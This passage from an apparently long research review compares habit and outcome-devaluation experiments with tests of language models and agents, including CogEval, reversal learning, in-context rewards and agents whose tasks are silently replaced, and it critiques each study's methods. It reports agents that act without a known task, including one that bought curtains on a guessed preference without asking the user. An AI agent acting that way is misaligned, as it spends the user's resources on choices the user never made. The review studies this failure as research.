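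The models may also have memorised the tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, that model could reconstruct the rest more than half the time. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to recall of memorised answers and reports no meaningful improvement on newly generated calculations. The explanation remains disputed, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit or did harm. Memorisation might explain some of the smaller gains that Xiong and colleagues found in Qwen models, but it is a poor explanation for Llama 8B, which gained the most and could complete only 3.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. It also can't explain all the gains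 that Mao and colleagues found, because they generated their own arithmetic problems.

A convincing test would need an environment with something to discover. Researchers could let one copy of a model explore an invented website without rewards and let another explore a different one for the same amount of time. Both copies would then attempt the same rewarded task on the first website. If the first copy needed fewer rewarded attempts, it would have learned something about that website during the unrewarded stage. If both did equally well, the unrewarded stage would have changed only how the model answers.

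## Reward changes presented to language models as text or trial outcomes

A language model with fixed weights can learn of a changed reward only from its input text. That text may state the change or list trial outcomes from which the model has to infer it.

### Human revaluation experiments as prompts

Ida Momennejad, who led the 2017 experiments with picture sequences and castle rooms, later helped turn such experiments into text. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) proposed CogEval, a procedure for testing mental abilities in language models, and applied it to planning.

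Their simplest prompt has the same structure as the six-state example. A lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50. The first question is which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money. In the reward revaluation version, the text then places the model in room 3, from which it enters room 5 and finds 100 dollars. Next, it starts in room 4 and finds that room 6 still holds 50. It then returns to the lobby and has to choose again.

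| What the model has read | Room 1 leads to | Room 2 leads to | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | $10 | $50 | Room 2 |
| Reward revaluation | $100 | $50 | Room 1 |
| Transition revaluation | $50 | $10 | Room 1 |

As in the human experiment, the new information starts from the middle rooms, so the model never reads about a trip from the lobby to the 100 dollars. It gets no feedback on its answer, which serves the purpose of an extinction test. But the model has no old habit to overcome, because it reads about the original rewards only once, just before they change. It can also find the largest amount in the text and look up which route leads there, which a model-free learner can't do. Passing the test therefore shows that a model can combine two passages, not that it can overcome a preference trained into its weights.

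The other prompts used five more graphs. One was a tree with seven rooms, and another doubled the length of the original routes and made some moves random. The remaining three had clusters of closely connected rooms with few links between clusters. Some versions replaced the rooms with people or objects. Momennejad and colleagues tested eight models. They collected 30 answers per prompt and temperature setting from the three OpenAI models, but only one from each of the others. Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made no significant difference.

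The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. In policy revaluation, a changed reward makes a new policy necessary.

| Model | No change | Reward revaluation | Policy revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| davinci-003 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Claude 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-20B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
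| Cohere 52B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Bard | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The published figures should be read with some caution. They include a ninth model, Pythia-20B, that is missing from the paper's list, and their caption describes a measure of agreement between clusterings, which doesn't fit these tasks. The caption also gives the standard error of GPT-4's reward revaluation score as 0.40. The standard error for 30 or more answers could not exceed about 0.1, so 0.40 is probably a standard deviation.

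A model that still relied on the old reward would do well before the change and badly after it. Only davinci-003 shows a large drop of this kind, from 0.66 to 0.34. GPT-4 did slightly better after the reward changed, so its errors seem to reflect general trouble with planning. Even for davinci-003, the score does not show how often a wrong answer was the room that used to be better, and the two averages may cover different mixes of graphs.

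The scores do not fit a successor learner either, which would handle changed rewards well and changed links badly. GPT-4 scored about the same on both, and Claude 1 did better when the links changed. In text, a new link is another sentence, no harder to process than a new amount of money. Policy revaluation was much harder for every model. In the castle experiment, people also struggled when a new reward changed the best door in a middle room. However, the models' low scores might have a simpler cause if many of these prompts used the tree, which was difficult for the models.

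Most of the striking errors came from the clustered graphs. The models could list which rooms were connected, but when planning a route they invented connections, took detours or went in circles. According to the conference version of the CogEval paper, more than 20 per cent of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented connection. On a task that required finding the shortest path to a room in a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at higher temperatures.

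Advice on how to search helped only sometimes. When the prompt explained breadth-first search (checking all rooms one step away, then all rooms two steps away, and so on), GPT-4 found more of the shortest paths within a cluster but hardly improved on paths to the next cluster. A prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00 on one kind of shortcut problem but left it at about 0.50 on another.

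These scores are now mainly of historical interest because current models often write out long reasoning before they answer. A search found no published repetition of CogEval on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest recent work tests reasoning models on the two-step task. The CogEval paper reports no human scores for the same prompts, so it is unclear how hard people would find them.

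### GPT-3 on the two-step task

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran 200 simulations of the two-step task with 20 trials each. In each trial, GPT-3 chose planet X or Y, reached it by spaceship 70 per cent of the time, and then traded with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. After a rare transition to the other planet, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its first choice if it found treasure (t = −6.16, p < 0.001) and more likely to if it found junk (t = 2.33, p = 0.01), as a planner would be.

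Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on model-based learning. But learners that don't plan can produce the same pattern, especially when the task is presented as text. The options were named after their destinations, so a model could pick the planet where it last read of treasure. The statistics also appear to treat trials from the same simulation as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Binz and Schulz warned that different wording might change the results and that such tasks may be too easy.

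*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on the two-step task, among other tasks, with their reasoning mode on and off. The comparison is useful because both modes use the same weights, but the task was a single session of about 25 trials. If 30 per cent of those trials had rare transitions, as in GPT-3's version, only seven or eight would help distinguish a planner from a simple model-free learner. A clear answer would need many more sessions, and option names that do not reveal where each option leads.

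### Changes the model must infer from its own results

In reversal learning, the better of two options becomes the worse one, and the agent must detect the switch from its wins and losses. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a choice between planets E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 coins, with probabilities that depended on a hidden state.

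| Hidden state | Chance of winning on E | Chance of winning on V |
|---|---|---|
| E better | 80% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| V better | 20% | 80% |

The state changed once the model had chosen the better planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials at the latest. In the equal state, the planet that had previously been worse counted as the better one. On the fixed schedule, the states followed the order of the table and then repeated. On the random schedule, either of the other two states was equally likely to come next. The instructions warned that the better planet might change several times. Each prompt listed all earlier choices and results, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Every model played 200 games of 250 trials on each schedule.

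All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured how often the models switched after a loss, and how many trials in a row they kept choosing the previously better planet after a change (perseveration).

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
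| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |

People switched after 49.5 per cent of losses and persevered for 2.9 trials. These figures seem to come from an earlier study, so the conditions may have differed.

The two planets' chances of winning average 50 per cent in every state, so a player choosing at random would win about 125 times. DeepSeek-V3.2 won less often than that on both schedules, and GPT-5.2 did on the fixed one. The task is hard for players who settle on one planet, because the state changes soon after they start choosing the better planet regularly.

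The perseveration figures may include correct choices. No state lasted longer than 16 trials, but DeepSeek-V3.2's average was 19.6 on one schedule and 27.4 on the other, so the count must have continued into later states, where the old choice could be right again. The random schedule can also go from "E better" to "equal" and back, so a quarter of the time the next state with a better planet favours the same planet as the last one. Under the published formula, correct choices of that planet then count as perseveration.

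Wang and colleagues found it notable that the random schedule increased both perseveration and wins. The return to the same planet could explain much of both increases. DeepSeek-V3.2's tendency to stick to its choice is still clear from its response to losses, which doesn't depend on this count.

A model that switches less often than people do after a single loss isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a player is 90 per cent sure that E is better and, for simplicity, ignores the equal state. A loss on E is four times as likely if V is better, so one loss lowers the player's confidence to 69 per cent and a second in a row to 36 per cent, at which point the player should switch. Counting how often the models switched after two or three losses in a row would be a better test than the overall rate.

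To find out why the models persisted, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple model-free learner to their choices. It stores a value Q for each planet and moves it towards each result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), with different learning rates for wins and losses. The two values set the chance of each choice:

probability of choosing E = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q for E − Q for V)))

A high β means the player almost always picks the planet with the higher value. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the fixed schedule, the fitted learning rate was 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, so a loss barely changed its estimate. Gemini-3-Flash had nearly equal rates, 0.25 and 0.26, but its β was 7.4, compared with 1.3 for people. If E's value is 0.3 higher than V's, a player with a β of 7.4 chooses E about 90 per cent of the time, while a player with a β of 1.3 chooses it about 60 per cent of the time.

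This explanation for Gemini-3-Flash depends on which learner the researchers fit. When they let each result also move the other planet's value in the opposite direction, the model's fitted rate for losses fell to 0.14, below its new rate of 0.37 for wins. They warn against reading such numbers as direct measurements of what happens inside a model.

Reversal learning also tests something different from devaluation. The agent loses coins directly when it keeps choosing the planet that has become worse, as when the model-free learner in the six-state example is allowed to relearn from state 1. A language model could therefore pass a reversal test by repeating choices that recently earned coins, without knowing what its actions lead to. A failure can show that a model does not adjust to losses from its own choices. Any single loss could have been bad luck, but DeepSeek-V3.2 often kept making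 the same choice even after it had lost repeatedly.

### Whether rewards in context teach anything

Researchers disagree on how much, if at all, language models use the rewards in their context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, claim that models can carry out reinforcement learning while their weights stay fixed. In their method, the model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward. The prompt for the next attempt includes the model's earlier attempts and their rewards, along with an instruction to try something different or build on the best attempts.

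In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted each of 100 problems 50 times and solved 90 per cent of them at least once, compared with 49 per cent when the 50 attempts were independent. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself rather than from checking the answers. It scored each step from 0 to 3 by how likely it seemed that the remaining numbers could still make 24. Song and colleagues also used ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that supplies its own rewards. GPT-4.1 mini did about 20 per cent better there than with methods such as Reflexion, in which a model writes comments on its failures.

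Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether such gains depend on the rewards. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, and changed only the rewards attached to its earlier attempts. They flipped the rewards so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, replaced them with random ones, or left them out. In every condition, the model did better than it did without any context, and by nearly the same amount. Flipped rewards slightly reduced performance on the programming problems, while random or missing rewards made no clear difference.

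In another test, six models were given the same five attempts with true, flipped or random rewards. True rewards beat both false kinds in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, they did better than no context but failed to beat both false kinds, and in 213 they brought no improvement. This is weaker evidence that the rewards were irrelevant than it appears, because ties counted against true rewards. If the rewards were irrelevant and ties were rare, true rewards should have beaten both false kinds by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved cases. They did so in about a tenth, so there were probably many ties, and on those problems the test could not have shown an effect of the rewards.

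Kwon and colleagues measured copying by showing Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem and counting how often it wrote one of them again. The model produced one of the ten 16.3 per cent of the time without seeing them, 34.3 per cent when it saw them without rewards, and 30.5 per cent when it saw them with their true rewards. When every program had a reward of zero, the model still repeated one about 27 per cent of the time. Telling it not to imitate the failures made almost no difference.

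The rewards did influence which programs it repeated, but only slightly.

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst program | Repeated the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Moving the best program to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising its rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. The worst program is the closest thing here to a devalued outcome. The model wrote it more than three times as often when shown it with its low reward as when it had not seen it. The model was copying the program. This resembles cached behaviour, but the program had never earned a high reward that the model could still be following.

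### Whether the two results conflict

Both groups found that showing a model its earlier attempts and their rewards improves its performance, and that models register the rewards. In Qwen3-32B, Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use. In 29 per cent of them, attention to an attempt correlated significantly with its reward, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

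They disagree about whether the rewards cause the improvement, and their designs differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Attempts in context | As many as fit | Up to ten |
| Score in the comparison | Best attempt so far | Each new attempt |
| Change to the rewards | All set to zero, or removed along with the instruction to build on good attempts | Flipped, randomised or removed |

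Song and colleagues saw performance drop when the reward was absent. But setting every reward to zero makes all the model's attempts look like failures, and it leaves no best attempts, even though the model is instructed to build on them. Removing both the rewards and that instruction changes two things at once. Kwon and colleagues used flipped and random rewards, which are a cleaner test because the prompt keeps its form and only the information is wrong. They also report that these changes still had little effect when they told the model to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards.

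Their models were smaller, though, and none had more than 100 billion parameters. In programming, a model can also assess whether an earlier attempt looks right without relying on the reward, so ignoring a false reward may be sensible. The 100 dollars in CogEval's chest is different because it is the model's only information about what the room is worth.

Song and colleagues' best evidence comes from a task where the model's existing knowledge helped little. They asked models to write the abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended and rewarded them for matching the real text. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the method with rewards kept improving for 200 rounds. Flipping the rewards in this task would be the best way to settle the dispute, since the attempts alone contain little information about the real abstract.

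So far, rewards in context seem able to guide a model when it has little other information, but they seem to have only a small effect when it can copy earlier attempts or judge them itself. A devaluation test that only relabelled a model's past successes as failures might therefore change the model's behaviour very little.

### Stored links and precomputed routes

A model that passes CogEval's reward revaluation could have stored the links between rooms and worked out the route when asked, or it could have worked out in advance where each starting room leads, much as a successor learner does. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied this difference in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, using relationships between people and other things. They gave 11 models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked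 how Alice and Carol were related. Models above about ten billion parameters could usually answer correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

The researchers then combined the internal activity from two texts:

1. They recorded the model's activity as it read that Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol.
2. They recorded it again for a text in which Alice has mother Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister.
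3. They took the activity from the first text and replaced the part for the second relationship, up to and including Carol's name, with the corresponding part from the other text.
4. They asked the model how Alice and Carol were related.

If the model had already worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, the inserted activity would contain "sister". If the model had stored only the link from Beth to Carol, it would combine this with the first link, from Alice to her daughter Beth, and answer "granddaughter". The models mostly gave the answer that fits stored links, but there were exceptions, especially in family trees, where some answers moved towards "sister". Qin and colleagues don't know why the models sometimes relied on relations they had already worked out.

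Storing links should make it easier to adapt to change, as it does for a model-based learner. The small GPT-2 model trained on random walks seemed to keep a running record of its position as it read instead of storing links. However, that model learned only grids, while the larger models learned from ordinary text.

The stored links are not always consistent with each other. Qin and colleagues edited a small part of a model's memory of the text, after which the model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. Changing a link in one direction may therefore leave the reverse direction unchanged.

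These experiments had no rewards and used chains of only two links, so they do not show how a model chooses after a reward changes. But they suggest a reason for GPT-4's errors in CogEval, where it could list the connections between rooms but not plan long routes. If a model has to join the links after reading the question, it must do more work to plan a longer route. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning may both help by allowing more computation for joining the links, although their experiments did not let the models reason in writing.

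## Language agents whose task is replaced while the context stays the same

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment by writing one command at a time. Its prompt contains a task, the actions so far and a description of the current situation. An experimenter can replace the task, keep the rest of the prompt the same and see whether the next command changes.

Replacing a language agent's task while keeping the context the same is only an analogue of outcome devaluation, because the agent reads a different goal and no outcome has lost its reward. As in a devaluation test, an agent that repeats the old action may have failed to register the change or may have registered it without acting on it, and only the second case resembles cached behaviour.

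### Acting without a readable task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested what agents do without a usable task. They used three text environments: ALFWorld, where the agent moves household objects around; ScienceWorld, where it does school science experiments; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They took 400 situations from recorded runs and replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx", leaving the history, current observation and available commands unchanged. The models had to write some analysis and then either give a command or ask the user a question. Each model answered ten times per situation. The table shows how often each model gave a command instead of asking a question.

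| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models generally acted more often when the next step was obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can obviously open the safe, while one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses when the next step was obvious and in 28.9 per cent when a choice was still open. Qwen3-8B acted nearly as often in both cases, in 99.5 and 95.4 per cent of its responses respectively.

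Many of these responses show that the model had noticed that the task was missing. Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, check whether each response acknowledged this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop and acknowledged the missing task in 920 of those responses. GPT-5.4 judged that all 920 actions depended on details that only the task could have supplied. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it did not know the user's goal, saw that an earlier step had selected grey curtains, assumed that the user wanted grey, and bought them. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing task in less than 3 per cent of its actions. However, its analyses had a median length of only 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek's, so it may have noticed the missing task without mentioning it.

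Guessing can be reasonable, because the history comes from a run with a real task and so contains clues to the goal, and opening a safe does no harm. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues started whole episodes with damaged tasks, such as "kettle shelf" instead of "put a kettle in the shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked for clarification in ALFWorld, yet it succeeded in 90.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 94.7 per cent with the full task. In ScienceWorld, where the damaged text left out things the agent couldn't guess, such as which result belonged in which box, success fell from 84.0 to 52.0 per cent. Of the 62 episodes that GPT-5.6-Sol failed only when the task was damaged, it asked no questions in 59.

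### Replacing one task with another

One test replaces the task with "xxxx", which gives the agent no new goal to adapt to. The other test gives it a complete new task that makes the recorded next action wrong. Liu and colleagues ran each of these cases in the environment to confirm that the old action violated the new task and that the agent could still complete the new task from that point.

Suppose a recorded run has reached a product page, where the next recorded action selects blue. The experimenter changes the task to ask for red but leaves the page and the history unchanged. The model has followed the new task if it selects red and repeated the old action if it selects blue.

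source-action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action / all responses

If the model answers five times and selects blue once, its persistence in this case is 20 per cent. The full test had 458 cases with five responses each. Responses without a readable command count as not repeating the old action, so a model can score low without doing the right thing.

Liu and colleagues followed seven models through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded responses. They trained each model separately for each environment, using 800 updates of eight examples each, or about four passes through the training examples. Each cell below gives persistence in per cent before training, after 20 updates and after 800 updates.

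| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 / 6.6 / 21.1 | 0.5 / 2.4 / 10.2 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 / 3.5 / 14.3 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 6.6 | 7.4 / 5.5 / 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 / 5.7 / 15.3 | 0.5 / 2.7 / 7.8 | 6.2 / 5.9 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 / 2.1 / 18.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 9.1 | 6.3 / 7.2 / 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 / 11.1 / 42.9 | 0.0 / 1.8 / 16.3 | 0.1 / 3.4 / 19.5 |
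| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 / 8.4 / 37.9 | 0.2 / 3.7 / 13.3 | 2.3 / 4.1 / 17.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 / 14.0 / 55.0 | 2.2 / 8.6 / 33.1 | 4.9 / 1.9 / 22.9 |

Persistence was higher after 800 updates than after 20 in all but one of the 21 combinations of model and environment, the exception being Qwen3-4B in WebShop. Only Ministral-8B in ALFWorld ended up repeating the old action more than half the time. Training Qwen3-8B on all three environments together also raised persistence, to between 5.9 and 11.4 per cent.

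The rise resembles the effect of long training on rats, but it could partly reflect growing skill. An untrained model may rarely select blue under any task because it hasn't learned how the shop works. Suppose training raises the rate at which a model selects blue from 20 to 90 per cent when the task is to select blue, and from 1 to 14 per cent when the task is to select red. Persistence has risen, but the gap between the two tasks has grown from 19 to 76 points, so the task has more influence on the choice than before. Measuring the rise from 20 updates instead of zero probably removes some of this problem, because by then the models have had time to learn the answer format. Showing that training makes a model less sensitive to its task would require comparing the two rates throughout training.

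The models also had no record of the task change. Their context showed the new task as if it had been there from the start, followed by a history that made sense only for the old one. At most, they could detect that the two didn't match.

In two recent tests, agents that use websites are told of the change during the run. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a simulated user interrupts the agent with a new request. Agents in the control runs are not interrupted but are still scored on the final request. When the user withdrew part of the original request, these uninformed agents often succeeded anyway, so success in such cases is weak evidence that an agent adapted. *DynaRev* (2026) delivers each revision when the agent reaches a milestone in its current task, because at a fixed step number a fast agent could be near the end and a slow one near the beginning.

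### Attention to the task

Liu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning teaches models to continue a familiar sequence without checking the task. If the recorded agent always bought a product after selecting its colour and size, a model can predict the purchase from those selections alone. Such a model does just as well in training as one that compares the product with the task.

To look for signs of this, they measured the attention weight from each word of the response to each word of the task, averaged over all layers and heads. For each environment, every model read the same 500 prompts with their recorded responses at each stage of training, so changes in what the models wrote could not affect the result. Attention to the task fell overall, and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations, most individual heads gave the task less weight after 800 updates than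 before training.

Attention weights can't prove that the models used the task less. Words after the task can take up information from it, and the response can then draw on those words. A large weight may also have little effect on the output, and an average over hundreds of heads can hide a few important ones. In WebShop, about two thirds of Qwen3-4B's heads gave the task less weight after training, yet the model's persistence fell slightly. Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that the decline in attention directly shows less reliance on the task, but they later acknowledge that the task can still influence the response indirectly, which is why they also replaced the tasks. Stronger evidence would come from blocking the information and watching the answer change, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with the direction words in their grid models.

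### Repeating the task and then ignoring it

If a model overlooks its task, making it restate the task first might help. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 800 updates on successful runs by GPT-5.4 in which every response began by restating the task. Persistence still rose from update 20 to update 800 in all three environments.

In one ALFWorld case, the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The agent was holding one phone next to a drawer and could have walked to the safe. The trained model stated the new task correctly but then put the phone in the drawer, which was the action recorded for the old task.

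Here the model had clearly read the new task, so this is a better example of failing to act on a change than a wrong command alone would be. But copying a sentence from the prompt takes little understanding. One could ask a separate copy of the model whether putting the phone in the drawer would help with the task. An answer of no would be much stronger evidence that the model could recognize the mistake. The agent could also have taken the phone out again, but the test counts only the next command, so it can't distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting failure.

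### A penalty for losing sensitivity to the task

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. It compares how well the model predicts a recorded response under the original task and under a similar one. The negative log-likelihood L is high when the model gives the response a low probability. If the model uses the task, L should be higher under the wrong task, so they track a ratio:

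ρ = L under the similar task / L under the original task

penalty = λ × max(0, log ρ at the start − log ρ now)

The training loss is the usual one plus this penalty, averaged over the examples in each update, with λ set to 0.3. For example, a response might start with an L of 1.0 under its own task and 1.5 under the similar one, a ratio of 1.5. If training lowers these values to 0.20 and 0.24, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the penalty is 0.3 × log(1.5/1.2), or about 0.07. If the second value were 0.30 instead, the ratio would still be 1.5 and there would be no penalty. The model can therefore get better at predicting the response without penalty, as long as the response stays proportionally harder to predict under the similar task.

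The tests used kinds of task or categories of product that were missing from the training data. Averaged over the three environments and three training runs, success rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the individual gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest gain for Qwen3-8B was in ScienceWorld, where success rose from 25.4 to 32.3 per cent. With random tasks instead of similar ones, success there was 24.7 per cent, no better than without the penalty. A random task may make the response so unlikely that the model has little to learn from the comparison.

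The penalty also lowered Qwen3-8B's persistence, but it covers the whole recorded response, including the reasoning before the command. If the reasoning mentions a blue shirt, the response will be hard to predict under a task that asks for red, even if the model would select blue whatever the task after reading that reasoning. Applying the penalty only to the command, without the recorded reasoning, would more directly make the action depend on the task.

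In a smaller reinforcement learning experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates in each environment, with and without an adapted form of the remedy. GRPO already makes responses that score below average less likely under their own task, and the adapted remedy makes some of them less likely under a similar task too.

| Environment | Persistence before | After ordinary training | After training with the remedy | Success, ordinary | Success, remedy |
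|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 28.4% | 70.4% | 74.5% |

Reward training also raised persistence in this model, so the effect isn't limited to copying recorded responses. In WebShop, persistence rose far more than in the fine-tuned version of the same model, which finished at 8.6 per cent, but in the other two environments it rose less. The remedy reduced persistence but left it above its starting level in all three environments. The remedy could also backfire on some examples, because selecting blue is wrong when the task asks for red but right when a similar task asks for blue. With only one small model, this experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and it doesn't test how readily a model switches after its own actions fail.

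### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In the replacement test, the old action fits a history that the model has just read. A model may also have memorised the answer to a well-known puzzle during training, and changing one condition of the puzzle can make that answer wrong. Testing a model with the changed puzzle is closer to the rat experiments because the old response comes from earlier learning.

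In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle changes the Fibonacci rabbit problem so that the first pair is permanently infertile and the population never grows. One reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues tried to separate misunderstanding from failure to act. Another model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy among only the responses that did:

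p-pass@1 = correct responses that recognised the condition / all responses that recognised the condition

The table gives results for the puzzles, first without extended reasoning and then with it. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, while each of the other pairs is one model run in two modes.

| Model | Recognised the condition | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% → 96.3% | 74.3% → 38.3% |
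| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% → 97.4% | 74.2% → 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0% → 97.3% | 66.2% → 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% → 79.7% | 80.0% → 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% → 94.1% | 70.1% → 69.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B recognised the condition in about 96 of every 100 responses, but only about 37 of those were correct. Extended reasoning seems to have helped this model notice the change while making it less likely to act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no such effect.

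Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) raised its accuracy on the altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the original versions from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent. However, o4-mini did better on the altered problems at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, so more reasoning wasn't always harmful.

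These results need some caution, because the judge looked for similarity to the reference solution, which is not quite the same as recognising the condition. The mathematics problems have a more serious fault. Of the six that Jang and colleagues print as examples, three are flawed:

- An equation has x = −1 as one of its accepted solutions, although this value makes a denominator zero.
- A problem about arranging the numbers 1 to 9 in a fraction gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) also meets the conditions and equals 1/84.
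- A problem asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

A model that reasons carefully could answer such problems correctly and be marked wrong. The puzzles have simpler answers and are better evidence, though all 80 are variations on only ten ideas.

Other tests have found similar mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered versions, often giving the memorised solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that were written like riddles but had a literal answer. The models looked for a trick in 49.7 per cent of their responses to these questions, compared with 82.7 per cent for real riddles, so they had adjusted only partly.

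### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with what their training usually rewards, such as writing code without comments or deliberately answering questions incorrectly. It has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. Thinking models mostly did better than non-thinking models, the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found. On the English items, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 per cent and the non-thinking version scored 40.3 per cent.

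In the type closest to task replacement, the prompt gives an instruction and later cancels or changes it. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 64.8 per cent on the English items of this type, compared with 59.3 per cent for the other version. The best model, o3-high, scored 84.6 per cent. In one failure, Claude 4 Opus was told to summarise a text, then to stop summarising and repeat another text with three emojis added, but it did both. Unlike the agents whose tasks were silently replaced, it was told explicitly that the old instruction no longer applied.

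The advantage of thinking disappeared on multiple-choice questions with no correct option, where a good response points out the error. On the English questions, Qwen3-235B scored 5.9 per cent with thinking and 34.8 per cent without it. In a similar case, Claude 4 Opus calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that 75 was not among the options, and chose 45 as if the question were an ordinary one.

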